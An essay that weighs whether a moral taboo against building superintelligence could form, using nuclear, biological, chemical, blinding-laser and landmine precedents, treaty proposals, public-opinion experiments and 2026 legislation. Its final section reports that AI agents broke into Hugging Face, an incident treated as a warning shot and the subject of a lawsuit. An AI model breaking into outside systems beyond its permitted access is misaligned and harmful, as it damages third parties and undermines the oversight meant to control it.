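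The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Diplomats later spent years negotiating a way to check compliance, but George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001.

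The lie about the meat suggests that the norm had some force, because Soviet leaders evidently thought the truth would disgrace them. But the norm led them to hide the programme rather than give it up.

The world survived this cheating because possessing biological weapons was not in itself a catastrophe. Soviet leaders would still have had to decide to use them, and both fear of retaliation and the older norm against use discouraged this. If those who fear superintelligence are right, no similar barrier would prevent catastrophe once a secret project had built it. An unverified ban would therefore be much riskier for AI than it was for biological weapons, although a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory.

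### Technologies that nobody finished

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about the dangers of new technologies, including intelligent machines. Joy did not believe anyone could build a shield against these dangers. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous. Critics usually reply that no country will give up something so useful while its rivals are working on it.

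Maas, whose 2019 article had drawn lessons from nuclear arms control, examined that reply in the essay *Paths Untaken* (2022). Maas argued that restraint has happened more often than people think, not that the world should hold back from advanced AI. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states, including South Africa, are known to have built a bomb, so roughly seven in ten of these efforts ended without one, though some never got far beyond discussion.

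Maas listed many other technologies that governments had abandoned or never pursued. In the cases below, the causes are a judgement from the wider historical record and not always the ones Maas gave:

| Technology | What happened | What probably did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| "Death dust", radioactive material spread as a weapon | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped it, although an attempt at a treaty had failed | Technical trouble and low military value |
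| Rain-making in war | The United States stopped seeding clouds in the Vietnam War in 1972 | Press exposure and political pressure |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Governments cancelled the programmes | Cost and the risk of a crash |
| Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's | It stayed on the drawing board | No clear military need |
| OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | A Soviet committee cancelled it | Rivalry between officials |

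Moral objections weren't the main cause in any of these cases, except perhaps as part of the outcry over rain-making. Maas credited treaties with ending the weather programmes, but the cloud-seeding stopped five years before states signed the relevant treaty in 1977. Maas found genuine concern about norms, risk or reputation in only a few cases, and acknowledged that motives are hard to separate.

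Maas suggested that people overlook this history because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while a weapon that was never built gets little mention, if any record of it survives. When a government does give up a technology, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to develop it.

That is a useful warning against fatalism, but a list of abandoned technologies can't show how often restraint succeeds. That would also require counting the technologies that states wanted just as much and built. The observers are also sometimes right, since an aircraft with a nuclear reactor on board really was a bad idea and giving it up took little restraint.

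Maas also acknowledged that AI lacks some of the conditions that made past restraint easier. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution owned the project, or if the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each new model and spend the money on the next, and because several of them compete, no single institution can cancel the work. Campaigners can do little about either fact. They can try to increase public dislike of superintelligence, but in Maas's cases dislike alone rarely led to restraint.

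### Slowing down, and whether a race is worth running

Katja Grace, who had earlier studied Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret, made a more direct case for restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (December 2022). Grace complained that people who expected AI to be catastrophic were mostly trying to make it safe before someone else built it, and had hardly considered persuading people not to build it. Grace pointed out that societies often slow down valuable technologies. For example, countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an elaborate agreement among them.

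Human genetic modification is probably the best example of a moral norm against making something. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But genetically modified babies take decades to grow up, so no government has had to fear that a rival would use them to overtake it within a year or two. We don't know whether the norm would survive that fear.

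Grace also doubted that AI is an arms race that each side has to join. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains something, but if winning might well kill the winner, staying out can be better even when a rival continues.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a country, losing to a rival with a safe system is worth 0, and extinction is worth −10. A rival working alone and without rushing has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, so staying out is worth −1. If the country joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, but rushing raises the risk of extinction to 15 per cent. Joining is then worth about −1.08, slightly worse than staying out. If rushing raised the risk only to 12 per cent, joining would be worth −0.76, and the country would do better to race.

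A government's decision whether to race to build AI depends on how much danger racing adds and how bad it would be to lose. A government that thought a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction would race whether the added danger was large or small. A moral norm might tip a close decision, but it would have trouble changing that government's mind.

### Restricting development or behaviour

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) suggested that a treaty modelled on the NPT might stigmatise particularly dangerous kinds of AI development. McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the stigma on governments that consider operating outside the NPT. Tannenwald, whom the paper cites, uses it to mean the norm against first use, which no state has broken. The stigma on building has a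 worse record, since India, Israel and Pakistan built the bomb without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one.

McNamara is cautious about how far the precedent goes. The NPT came into force about 25 years after the first bombs. Once developed, AI is much easier to copy than a warhead, so McNamara would back up the stigma with licences and by tracking the chips that companies use for training. Governments would also struggle to agree on which dangers to tackle first. Narrower military problems might be an easier start, but McNamara thought even that unlikely in 2024.

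In the meantime, one power could make a limited concession and keep inviting the others to match it, a Cold War idea called *graduated reciprocation in tension reduction*. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to try this, since it is behind in AI and less interested in military advantage. But for the same reasons, its concessions would be less valuable to the United States and China, which would have little reason to respond.

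In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) would put most effort into norms of behaviour and less into restricting development. By their count, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so governments have no monopoly to defend. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can take it back, and other people can cheaply remove its safeguards.

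The precedents cited for norms of behaviour are agreements that left dangerous technology in place. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other without giving up any ships. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit and makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although both countries kept the ability to do it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise, so norms of behaviour have compliance problems as well.

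Klyman and Piliero argue that such rules can last longer because they don't refer to a particular technology, which may soon change. This would be an advantage for a rule about AI propaganda, for instance. But all their precedents restrain people who can choose what to do with their ships, rockets or software. That kind of restraint doesn't help against a system that acts against its owner's wishes.

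They partly allow for this. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before deploying them, and governments could limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips. In practice, their proposals resemble McNamara's, since both papers favour oversight of chips and companies and neither calls for a flat ban on superintelligence.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

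In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. Browne and more than 800 other prominent people signed it.

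The institute's own polling found that only 5 per cent of Americans favoured rapid, unregulated development of advanced AI, while more than 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. That support could weaken. In Horowitz's survey, opposition to autonomous weapons weakened once people heard about rivals' programmes, and anyone arguing against a ban on superintelligence would mention rivals immediately.

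Some supporters used moral language. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous and unnecessary. The Statement itself is milder because, unlike the taboo on cannibalism, it sets out conditions for lifting the ban. These conditions probably attracted signatories who would have refused a permanent ban, but they also allow a company to argue that it has met them.

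Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argued that enforcing the ban would lead to a single authorised institution for building superintelligence, run by governments that already have armies and police. Ball thought this might be the worst possible way to build it.

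Scientists can sometimes establish that something is safe before they try it. Browne recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that this was extraordinarily unlikely. They could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. Until someone develops one, the prohibition would be permanent in practice, unless governments set up the sort of institution Ball fears.

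Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty to ban superintelligence. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that governments could enforce one because advanced AI depends on a large and visible industry. One Taiwanese company makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Members could respond to a violation with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti thinks the opportunity may last only a few years, because better algorithms and chips could make a project small enough to hide. In September, Miotti (2026) told governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* not to wait for "another warning shot".

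Miotti argues that rivals can cooperate, noting that people once doubted nuclear non-proliferation too and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the second point is about the norm against using nuclear weapons, not about non-proliferation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, but according to its preamble, the proposed treaty's stability depends on verification.

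Miotti and Browne appeal to self-interest more than to conscience. They argue that no state has an interest in a system that nobody can control. If every government and company believed this, a ban would hardly need a stigma to support it. A ban is harder to sustain against a developer who believes that its own system will stay under control. A moral norm would have to stop that developer from building something it expected to work, and the history of biological and nuclear weapons offers few examples of a norm doing so.

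### Governments and developers in late 2026

Legislators in two countries have put the idea into bills. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one on 8 September that would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, which covers everything from training a model to running it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The subject was still new to Parliament. Davies (2026) announced the first Commons debate on it only on 18 November, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

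Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill two weeks after Sobel's. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News likened to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress.

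The libertarian magazine Reason objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban (Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026)). If that is right, the definition is too broad or the ban is too late. Either would weaken a norm against building such AI, because people rarely come to see something they already use at work as unthinkable.

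At the United Nations that week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and António Guterres called for its "responsible pacing", according to Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre wanted governments to go further and halt *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

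The developers had also begun to call for restraint, though not for a ban. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). ABC News noted in the full title of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that acting on the agreement was another matter, and within days the industry had split over whether to coordinate a slowdown (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make one unlikely.

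Slowing down is also a different aim from refusing to build. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 because it thought people could postpone but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On that view, superintelligence is something to approach carefully, whereas a taboo would forbid building it.

Stigma tends to make people hide what they are doing, as Soviet leaders hid their anthrax, but AI companies advertise their work. Altman, quoted by Miotti, has said that OpenAI is "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Trump announced at the UN that artificial intelligence would now officially be called "super intelligence". Other leaders ignored the change, but if it caught on, campaigners would lose the word they use to distinguish the kind of AI they want to forbid from other AI.

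## Whether stigma needs a catastrophe first

Campaigners against superintelligence want a prohibition before anything goes badly wrong, whereas the nuclear taboo developed after the atomic bombings of August 1945. Those bombings killed at least 110,000 people by the end of that year, and perhaps nearly twice as many. The AI argument's fifth premise is that a norm can form in time without a founding catastrophe. Critics of this premise say that the stigma on nuclear weapons rested on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that no comparable stigma will form around AI because nothing like them has happened with AI.

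In 2021, Chesterman expected governments to find it difficult to agree on meaningful global regulation of AI without evidence of its destructive power. People in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still suffering from the bombs when President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, but AI had produced no "comparably visceral evidence." The founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council powers that the League of Nations had lacked, and Chesterman thinks this was partly because they were negotiating while bombs were still falling.

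Chesterman wrote about regulation, not moral disgrace, and called agreement difficult, not impossible. People who make the full objection go further, and they tend to confuse three claims: that a catastrophe is necessary for stigma to form, that the horror of a catastrophe is sufficient to produce stigma, and that a catastrophe only speeds up a stigma that could form anyway. Only the claim that a catastrophe is necessary would defeat the fifth premise outright. If a catastrophe only speeds up the process, campaigners have to ask how long they would need without one. Whether a catastrophe is sufficient matters most to people who expect a future AI disaster to create stigma without campaigning.

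### American approval in 1945

Gallup polled Americans between 10 and 15 August 1945, as Japan was surrendering, and found that 85 per cent approved of the bombings and 10 per cent disapproved (Gallup, 2005). In September the National Opinion Research Center asked people what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. Pew Research Center reports that 44 per cent would have bombed one city at a time, 23 per cent would have wiped out cities in general, 26 per cent would have dropped the bomb where nobody lived, and only 4 per cent would not have used it.

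These people knew that the bomb had destroyed two cities, and they believed that it had hastened the end of the war, as Gallup noted that September. They knew much less about the injuries. American officials censored reports from occupied Japan, and Koch and Wells (2019) recall in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* that General Groves told a Senate committee in November that radiation was a pleasant way to die. The bomb was popular immediately after it destroyed two cities, so the claim that a catastrophe is enough to create stigma fails in the case that inspired it.

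But approval of the 1945 bombings is an imperfect measure of the taboo. In August 1950, with American forces retreating in Korea, Gallup found 60 per cent of Americans against using the bomb there, 28 per cent in favour and 12 per cent with no opinion. Unless approval of the 1945 bombings had collapsed in five years, many of the 60 per cent must have approved of them while opposing the bomb's use in Korea. Their reasons may have been practical, since the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb the year before.

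American approval of the original decision has also fallen since, but slowly. It was still 53 per cent in 1990, according to Pew Research Center. In a recent Pew survey, 35 per cent called the bombings justified, 31 per cent called them unjustified and 33 per cent weren't sure, Mahoning Matters reported. The question's wording had changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A taboo on using a weapon again evidently doesn't require people to condemn its first use.

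### The hydrogen bomb test of 1954

Mass protest began after an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and it exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the announced danger zone. Its 23 crewmen fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese shoppers stopped buying tuna, and a petition against hydrogen bombs gathered more than 30 million signatures.

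This accident provoked a larger movement than the deliberate destruction of two cities, probably for two reasons. Nobody could say that the test had ended a war, and fallout threatened people who had thought of the bomb as something that happened to an enemy.

Hiroshima still affected how people understood the accident. Japanese readers recognised the fishermen's symptoms because they had heard of them before. Japanese publishers could freely print photographs of the injured only after the occupation ended in 1952. Survivors had also begun to make the symptoms known outside Japan. John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which filled an issue of The New Yorker in August 1946, followed six survivors through the explosion and its aftermath. In 1956 survivors founded a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

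Survivors of the atomic bombings still speak publicly. Asagiri reported that Katsuko Tanaka, who survived Hiroshima, joined a forum on nuclear disarmament in October 2026 at an interfaith meeting in Assisi, where participants also discussed AI. Campaigners against superintelligence have no such witnesses because the disaster they warn of hasn't happened.

The bombings therefore contributed to the stigma, but this took years and depended on people's work. That fits Tannenwald's history, in which activists, diplomats and presidents had to set the bomb apart from other weapons. We can't tell from this whether they could have done so if no city had been bombed.

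### Whether calm helps

Hansen (2014), in *From nuclear bombs to killer robots*, came close to reversing the objection by arguing that new weapons escape moral judgement when they first appear in a crisis. Americans associated the atomic bomb with victory and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, armed drones with the defeat of al-Qaeda. By the time anyone looked more soberly at either weapon, people had grown used to it. In 2014 the public faced no large and immediate threat that would excuse autonomous weapons, so Hansen thought people could stigmatise and ban them before anyone used them.

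This explains the 1945 polls well. It also suggests that the first prominent use of an AI weapon could make such weapons more acceptable. If autonomous drones broke the siege of a friendly city, many people would probably celebrate them, and campaigners would find it harder to call them monstrous.

Hansen, who called a ban in advance "an experiment", doesn't consider that calm lets diplomats put the matter off year after year. They did so at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where eight years of relative calm, from 2014 to 2022, produced many meetings and no binding rule. Then Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave armies an urgent reason to make drones more autonomous.

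Hansen also thought it unprecedented to debate a new weapon at such a time, but governments had done so at least twice before, over gas shells and blinding lasers. Those cases are the best test of whether a stigma can develop before a catastrophe.

### Gas shells before gas warfare

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gases, though no army had such shells in service. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to agree. He argued that nobody could yet say whether the shells would be inhumane, and that suffocating men with gas was no crueller than drowning them by torpedoing their ship. Most of the other delegates were evidently willing to condemn a weapon they had never seen. Poison already had a bad reputation, and the ban didn't require them to give up any weapon they were using.

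The ban failed its first serious test in April 1915, when German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders. German officials could argue that this kept to the ban's wording because the gas wasn't fired in shells. Other armies soon used gas too, and by the end of the war it had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million.

The political scientist Richard Price nevertheless argued in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) that the 1899 declaration mattered. New weapons have often shocked people at first and then become ordinary. Gas didn't, in Price's account, partly because states had already treated it as a separate category of weapon, so that using it counted as breaking a rule. After the war they had a prohibition to return to, and they renewed it in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

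A defender of the objection can reply that the prohibition became strong only after a million men had been gassed. That seems right, and it is compatible with Price's argument. States adopted the prohibition before a catastrophe, but they mostly began to respect it after one. An opponent of autonomous weapons could accept this precedent, though it is grim. It is of little use to someone who thinks the first uncontrollable superintelligence would also be the last, because they need the norm to hold the first time.

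The size of a disaster also doesn't determine how strong the stigma will be. In *The lesser evil?* (2023), 2,350 people in the United States and Britain judged imaginary strikes in a war with North Korea. They considered nuclear weapons more destructive and indiscriminate than chemical ones, but were more averse to the chemical strikes. A later American experiment ranked nuclear weapons last, behind biological and chemical ones, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*. The two studies differ on which weapon people condemn most, but in both, people reacted to the kind of weapon as well as to the harm it did.

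In the American experiment, respondents preferred cyber attacks to every other kind of strike, even when the casualties and the chance of success were the same. People seem to mind harm less when it comes through a computer, which may make AI harder to stigmatise.

### Lasers, landmines and autonomy

Blinding lasers are the strongest counterexample to the claim that stigma needs a catastrophe. Armed forces in about thirty countries took an interest in military lasers from the 1960s. A laser that disables a tank's optical sensors can also blind its crew. In October 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, through a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Some variants had already reached the battlefield, but no army had blinded soldiers with them on any scale.

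Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, explain why people could condemn blinding lasers when the weapons had hardly any victims. Blindness was already a familiar injury, which anyone can imagine and most people dread. Societies had also cared for soldiers blinded in earlier wars, including by gas in the First World War. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings at which experts considered the medical, psychological and legal effects of these weapons. The experts could describe sudden, incurable blindness, followed by depression and isolation, without waiting for a laser to cause it. Their descriptions helped to answer the argument that it is kinder to blind an enemy than to kill him.

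An earlier attempt to restrict laser weapons had failed. In the 1970s diplomats discussed lasers as future weapons, which seemed much less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people. By the late 1980s the technology was closer, and campaigners talked about the blindness lasers would cause rather than presenting them as future weapons.

The ban on blinding laser weapons required states to give up little. The United States first opposed the ban and then became a leading supporter, but it insisted on a narrow version that did not cover accidental injuries. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and destroying sensors. The case shows that stigma can come before a catastrophe, at least when states have little to lose.

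Landmines caused decades of suffering without being stigmatized, until a campaign turned the injuries into a scandal. Critics had called mines barbarous and cowardly when armies introduced them in the nineteenth century, but soldiers and lawyers gradually accepted them. By the late twentieth century, most governments considered them useful, defensive and legal. Campaigners then gathered figures from field hospitals, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and questioned how much mines helped armies to win. They formed an international campaign in 1992, and states signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1997.

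The three cases compare as follows:

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm known before the campaign | Very little | A great deal | None clearly established |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Loss of a limb | None of its own |
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Machines should not decide to kill |
| Main legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Spare civilians | Human control, not yet binding law |
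| Outcome | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | Mandate to work on an "instrument" by 2028 |

The campaign against autonomous weapons lacks advantages that helped the other two. These weapons cause no characteristic injury that doctors could point to, and they may look like any other weapon from the outside. Rosert and Sauer add that the phrase "killer robots" makes them sound like science fiction, so opponents can call a ban premature, as diplomats once did with lasers.

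Rosert and Sauer therefore advised the campaign to stop copying its predecessors. They wanted it to rely less on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, since better software might be able to. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and asking states to accept a duty of human control. They also advised campaigners to stay within the CCW but press it to decide by majority vote, which the convention permits.

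The argument from dignity suits a norm that has to be in place before a catastrophe, because it doesn't depend on how many people die. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as a data point, and that this is equally wrong if the person is a soldier. One objection is that the victim is dead either way. They reply that it matters to the dying person whether anyone made a decision, and matters even more to the society responsible, because when a machine decides, nobody in that society has to bear the burden of having killed.

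The appeal to dignity was expected to produce a gut reaction in the public. The evidence since then is discouraging. In the 2023 experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, the appeal moved Americans less than information about accidents did, and the CCW still hasn't adopted majority voting.

### How much time a disaster saves

A disaster seems to speed up rule-making. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. By September, states had adopted a treaty obliging them to report such accidents. Chesterman expects governments to accept a similar duty soon after the first real AI emergency, if not before. The laser ban, which no disaster preceded, took nine years after Sweden and Switzerland took up the cause in 1986. But the two cases differ in many other ways, and reporting an accident is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon,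 so the gap between five months and nine years exaggerates the disaster's effect.

Scientists have sometimes held back without a disaster. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and put off the most dangerous experiments. But almost all of these biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the leading researchers could fit into one conference. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they produced principles that soon became one set among dozens. The 1975 pause was also for safety, and it left no moral stigma on the experiments, which later resumed.

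A scandal can also change what companies say. Chesterman treats the Cambridge Analytica affair as a turning point. In March 2018 a whistle-blower said publicly that Facebook users' data had been harvested for political campaigns, and Facebook lost more than $130 billion in market value within a week. Chesterman notes that Microsoft, Google and IBM all published principles for AI around then. The evidence only partly supports the connection, because Microsoft published in January, before the whistle-blower came forward, and Google was also facing a protest by its employees over military work.

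### Whether imagination can replace experience

If a catastrophe creates stigma by making harm vivid, a vivid description might do the same. Koch and Wells tested this with the polling firm YouGov in 2018. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a country trying to develop nuclear weapons. Some respondents read nothing about the aftermath, while others read what each strike would do to buildings and the environment, or to the people living there.

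Of the respondents who read about the effects of a nuclear strike on people, 14 per cent chose the nuclear strike, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not. The information made a larger difference when respondents judged a president who had already ordered a nuclear strike, lowering approval from 67 to 35 per cent. One respondent chose the nuclear strike believing that its victims would not suffer, which is close to what Groves had told the Senate.

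Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) adds that the descriptions reduced support partly through self-interest, because readers thought about what such weapons could do to their own country. In a separate experiment, support fell when respondents read about the risk of nuclear retaliation. Koch and Wells concluded that Americans have a fragile tradition of non-use, not really a taboo.

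The effect may fade, since the experiment measured it soon after people had read the descriptions. A more serious limit on applying the result to AI is that the descriptions were persuasive because they were true, and we know they were true largely because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The experiment shows that people can learn from a catastrophe they didn't live through, but not that they can learn the same lesson without a catastrophe.

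Campaigners against superintelligence have to describe a catastrophe that has never happened, and they usually describe it as the death of everyone. That may be a poor choice, because people tend to feel less for each victim as the number grows, an effect Slovic and colleagues call *psychic numbing*. Hersey's *Hiroshima*, by contrast, described the atomic bombing through the experiences of six survivors.

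Fiction might take the place of a catastrophe, and campaigners' critics have long accused them of relying on it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the accusation on 1,000 Americans, as they explained on the political science site Good Authority. They asked which popular films and series people had seen, including several with murderous robots. Half the respondents answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Some read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Neither the order of the questions nor the name made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about it. But they may also differ from other people in other ways, so the films may not be the cause.

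Asking people about a film exposes them to very little fiction. In the three experiments of *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Stories can evidently change political attitudes, but these experiments didn't test whether they can make people regard a technology as shameful.

The most ambitious attempt was *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched short film that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017 with advice from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In the film, someone murders politicians and students with tiny drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. The film addresses one of the difficulties that Rosert and Sauer describe by giving autonomy a recognisable shape and a particular way of killing.

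Paul Scharre objected at the time that governments could defend against such drones and had little reason to let terrorists have them. Even a well-made warning therefore invited argument about whether it was realistic, which photographs from Hiroshima did not. The film also did not lead to a rush of support from governments. Twenty-six states supported a ban on autonomous weapons in April 2018, five months after its release, and 30 did two years later.

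Campaigners who warn about something unseen also risk looking silly. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter recounts that disarmament groups at first turned down the scientists who asked for their help, fearing that people would treat autonomous weapons as science fiction. The groups started their campaign in 2013, six years after scientists began warning about the weapons.

Campaigners had reason to fear that science fiction would be used to discredit them. At the UN meeting in Geneva in May 2014, one expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonising the weapons. Ronald Arkin accused the campaign of "hype". Carpenter, who was there, noticed that it was speakers trying to dismiss the campaign who brought up science fiction, while the campaigners talked about law and human control. The campaigners had adopted the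 name "killer robots" partly as a defence, because journalists were already using science fiction images and it seemed better to deal with the joke at once. Carpenter's later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), drew on interviews with campaigners and observation of their events.

Ridicule is probably the clearest disadvantage of having no catastrophe to point to. It didn't stop the campaign, but it made some organisations hesitate for years.

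### The incidents of 2026

By the end of 2026, advocates of restraint in AI could cite real events, not only films. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot". In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month in *AISN #81*.

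Attention can surge without moral opinion changing. The Future of Life Institute's poll dates from 2025, so it can't show what either event changed, but it suggests that most Americans already wanted limits.

The effects on law are easier to see. The British and American bills to prohibit superintelligence followed in September, though neither has become law. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September, but disagreement over coordination soon arose.

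It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused, because the resignation, the bills and the executives' statements came so close together. The break-in was a minor catastrophe. It produced no photographs of injured people, and it was a cyber attack, the kind of harm that people condemned least, according to the Prague researchers' summary. Unlike the possible autonomous attack in Libya, it became public within weeks, and nobody seriously disputed that AI agents had carried it out.

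The break-in's nearest nuclear counterpart is the 1954 test at Bikini, another experiment that got out of hand and harmed outsiders. The American government treated the harm as an accident, enlarged the danger zone and paid Japan compensation. The protesters refused to discuss the size of the zone and objected to the bomb itself. California's lawsuit over inadequate safeguards is closer to the government's view, and the bills to prohibit superintelligence are closer to the protesters'. But fallout had reached people's food, while hardly anyone outside the industry noticed any effect of the break-in on their own lives.
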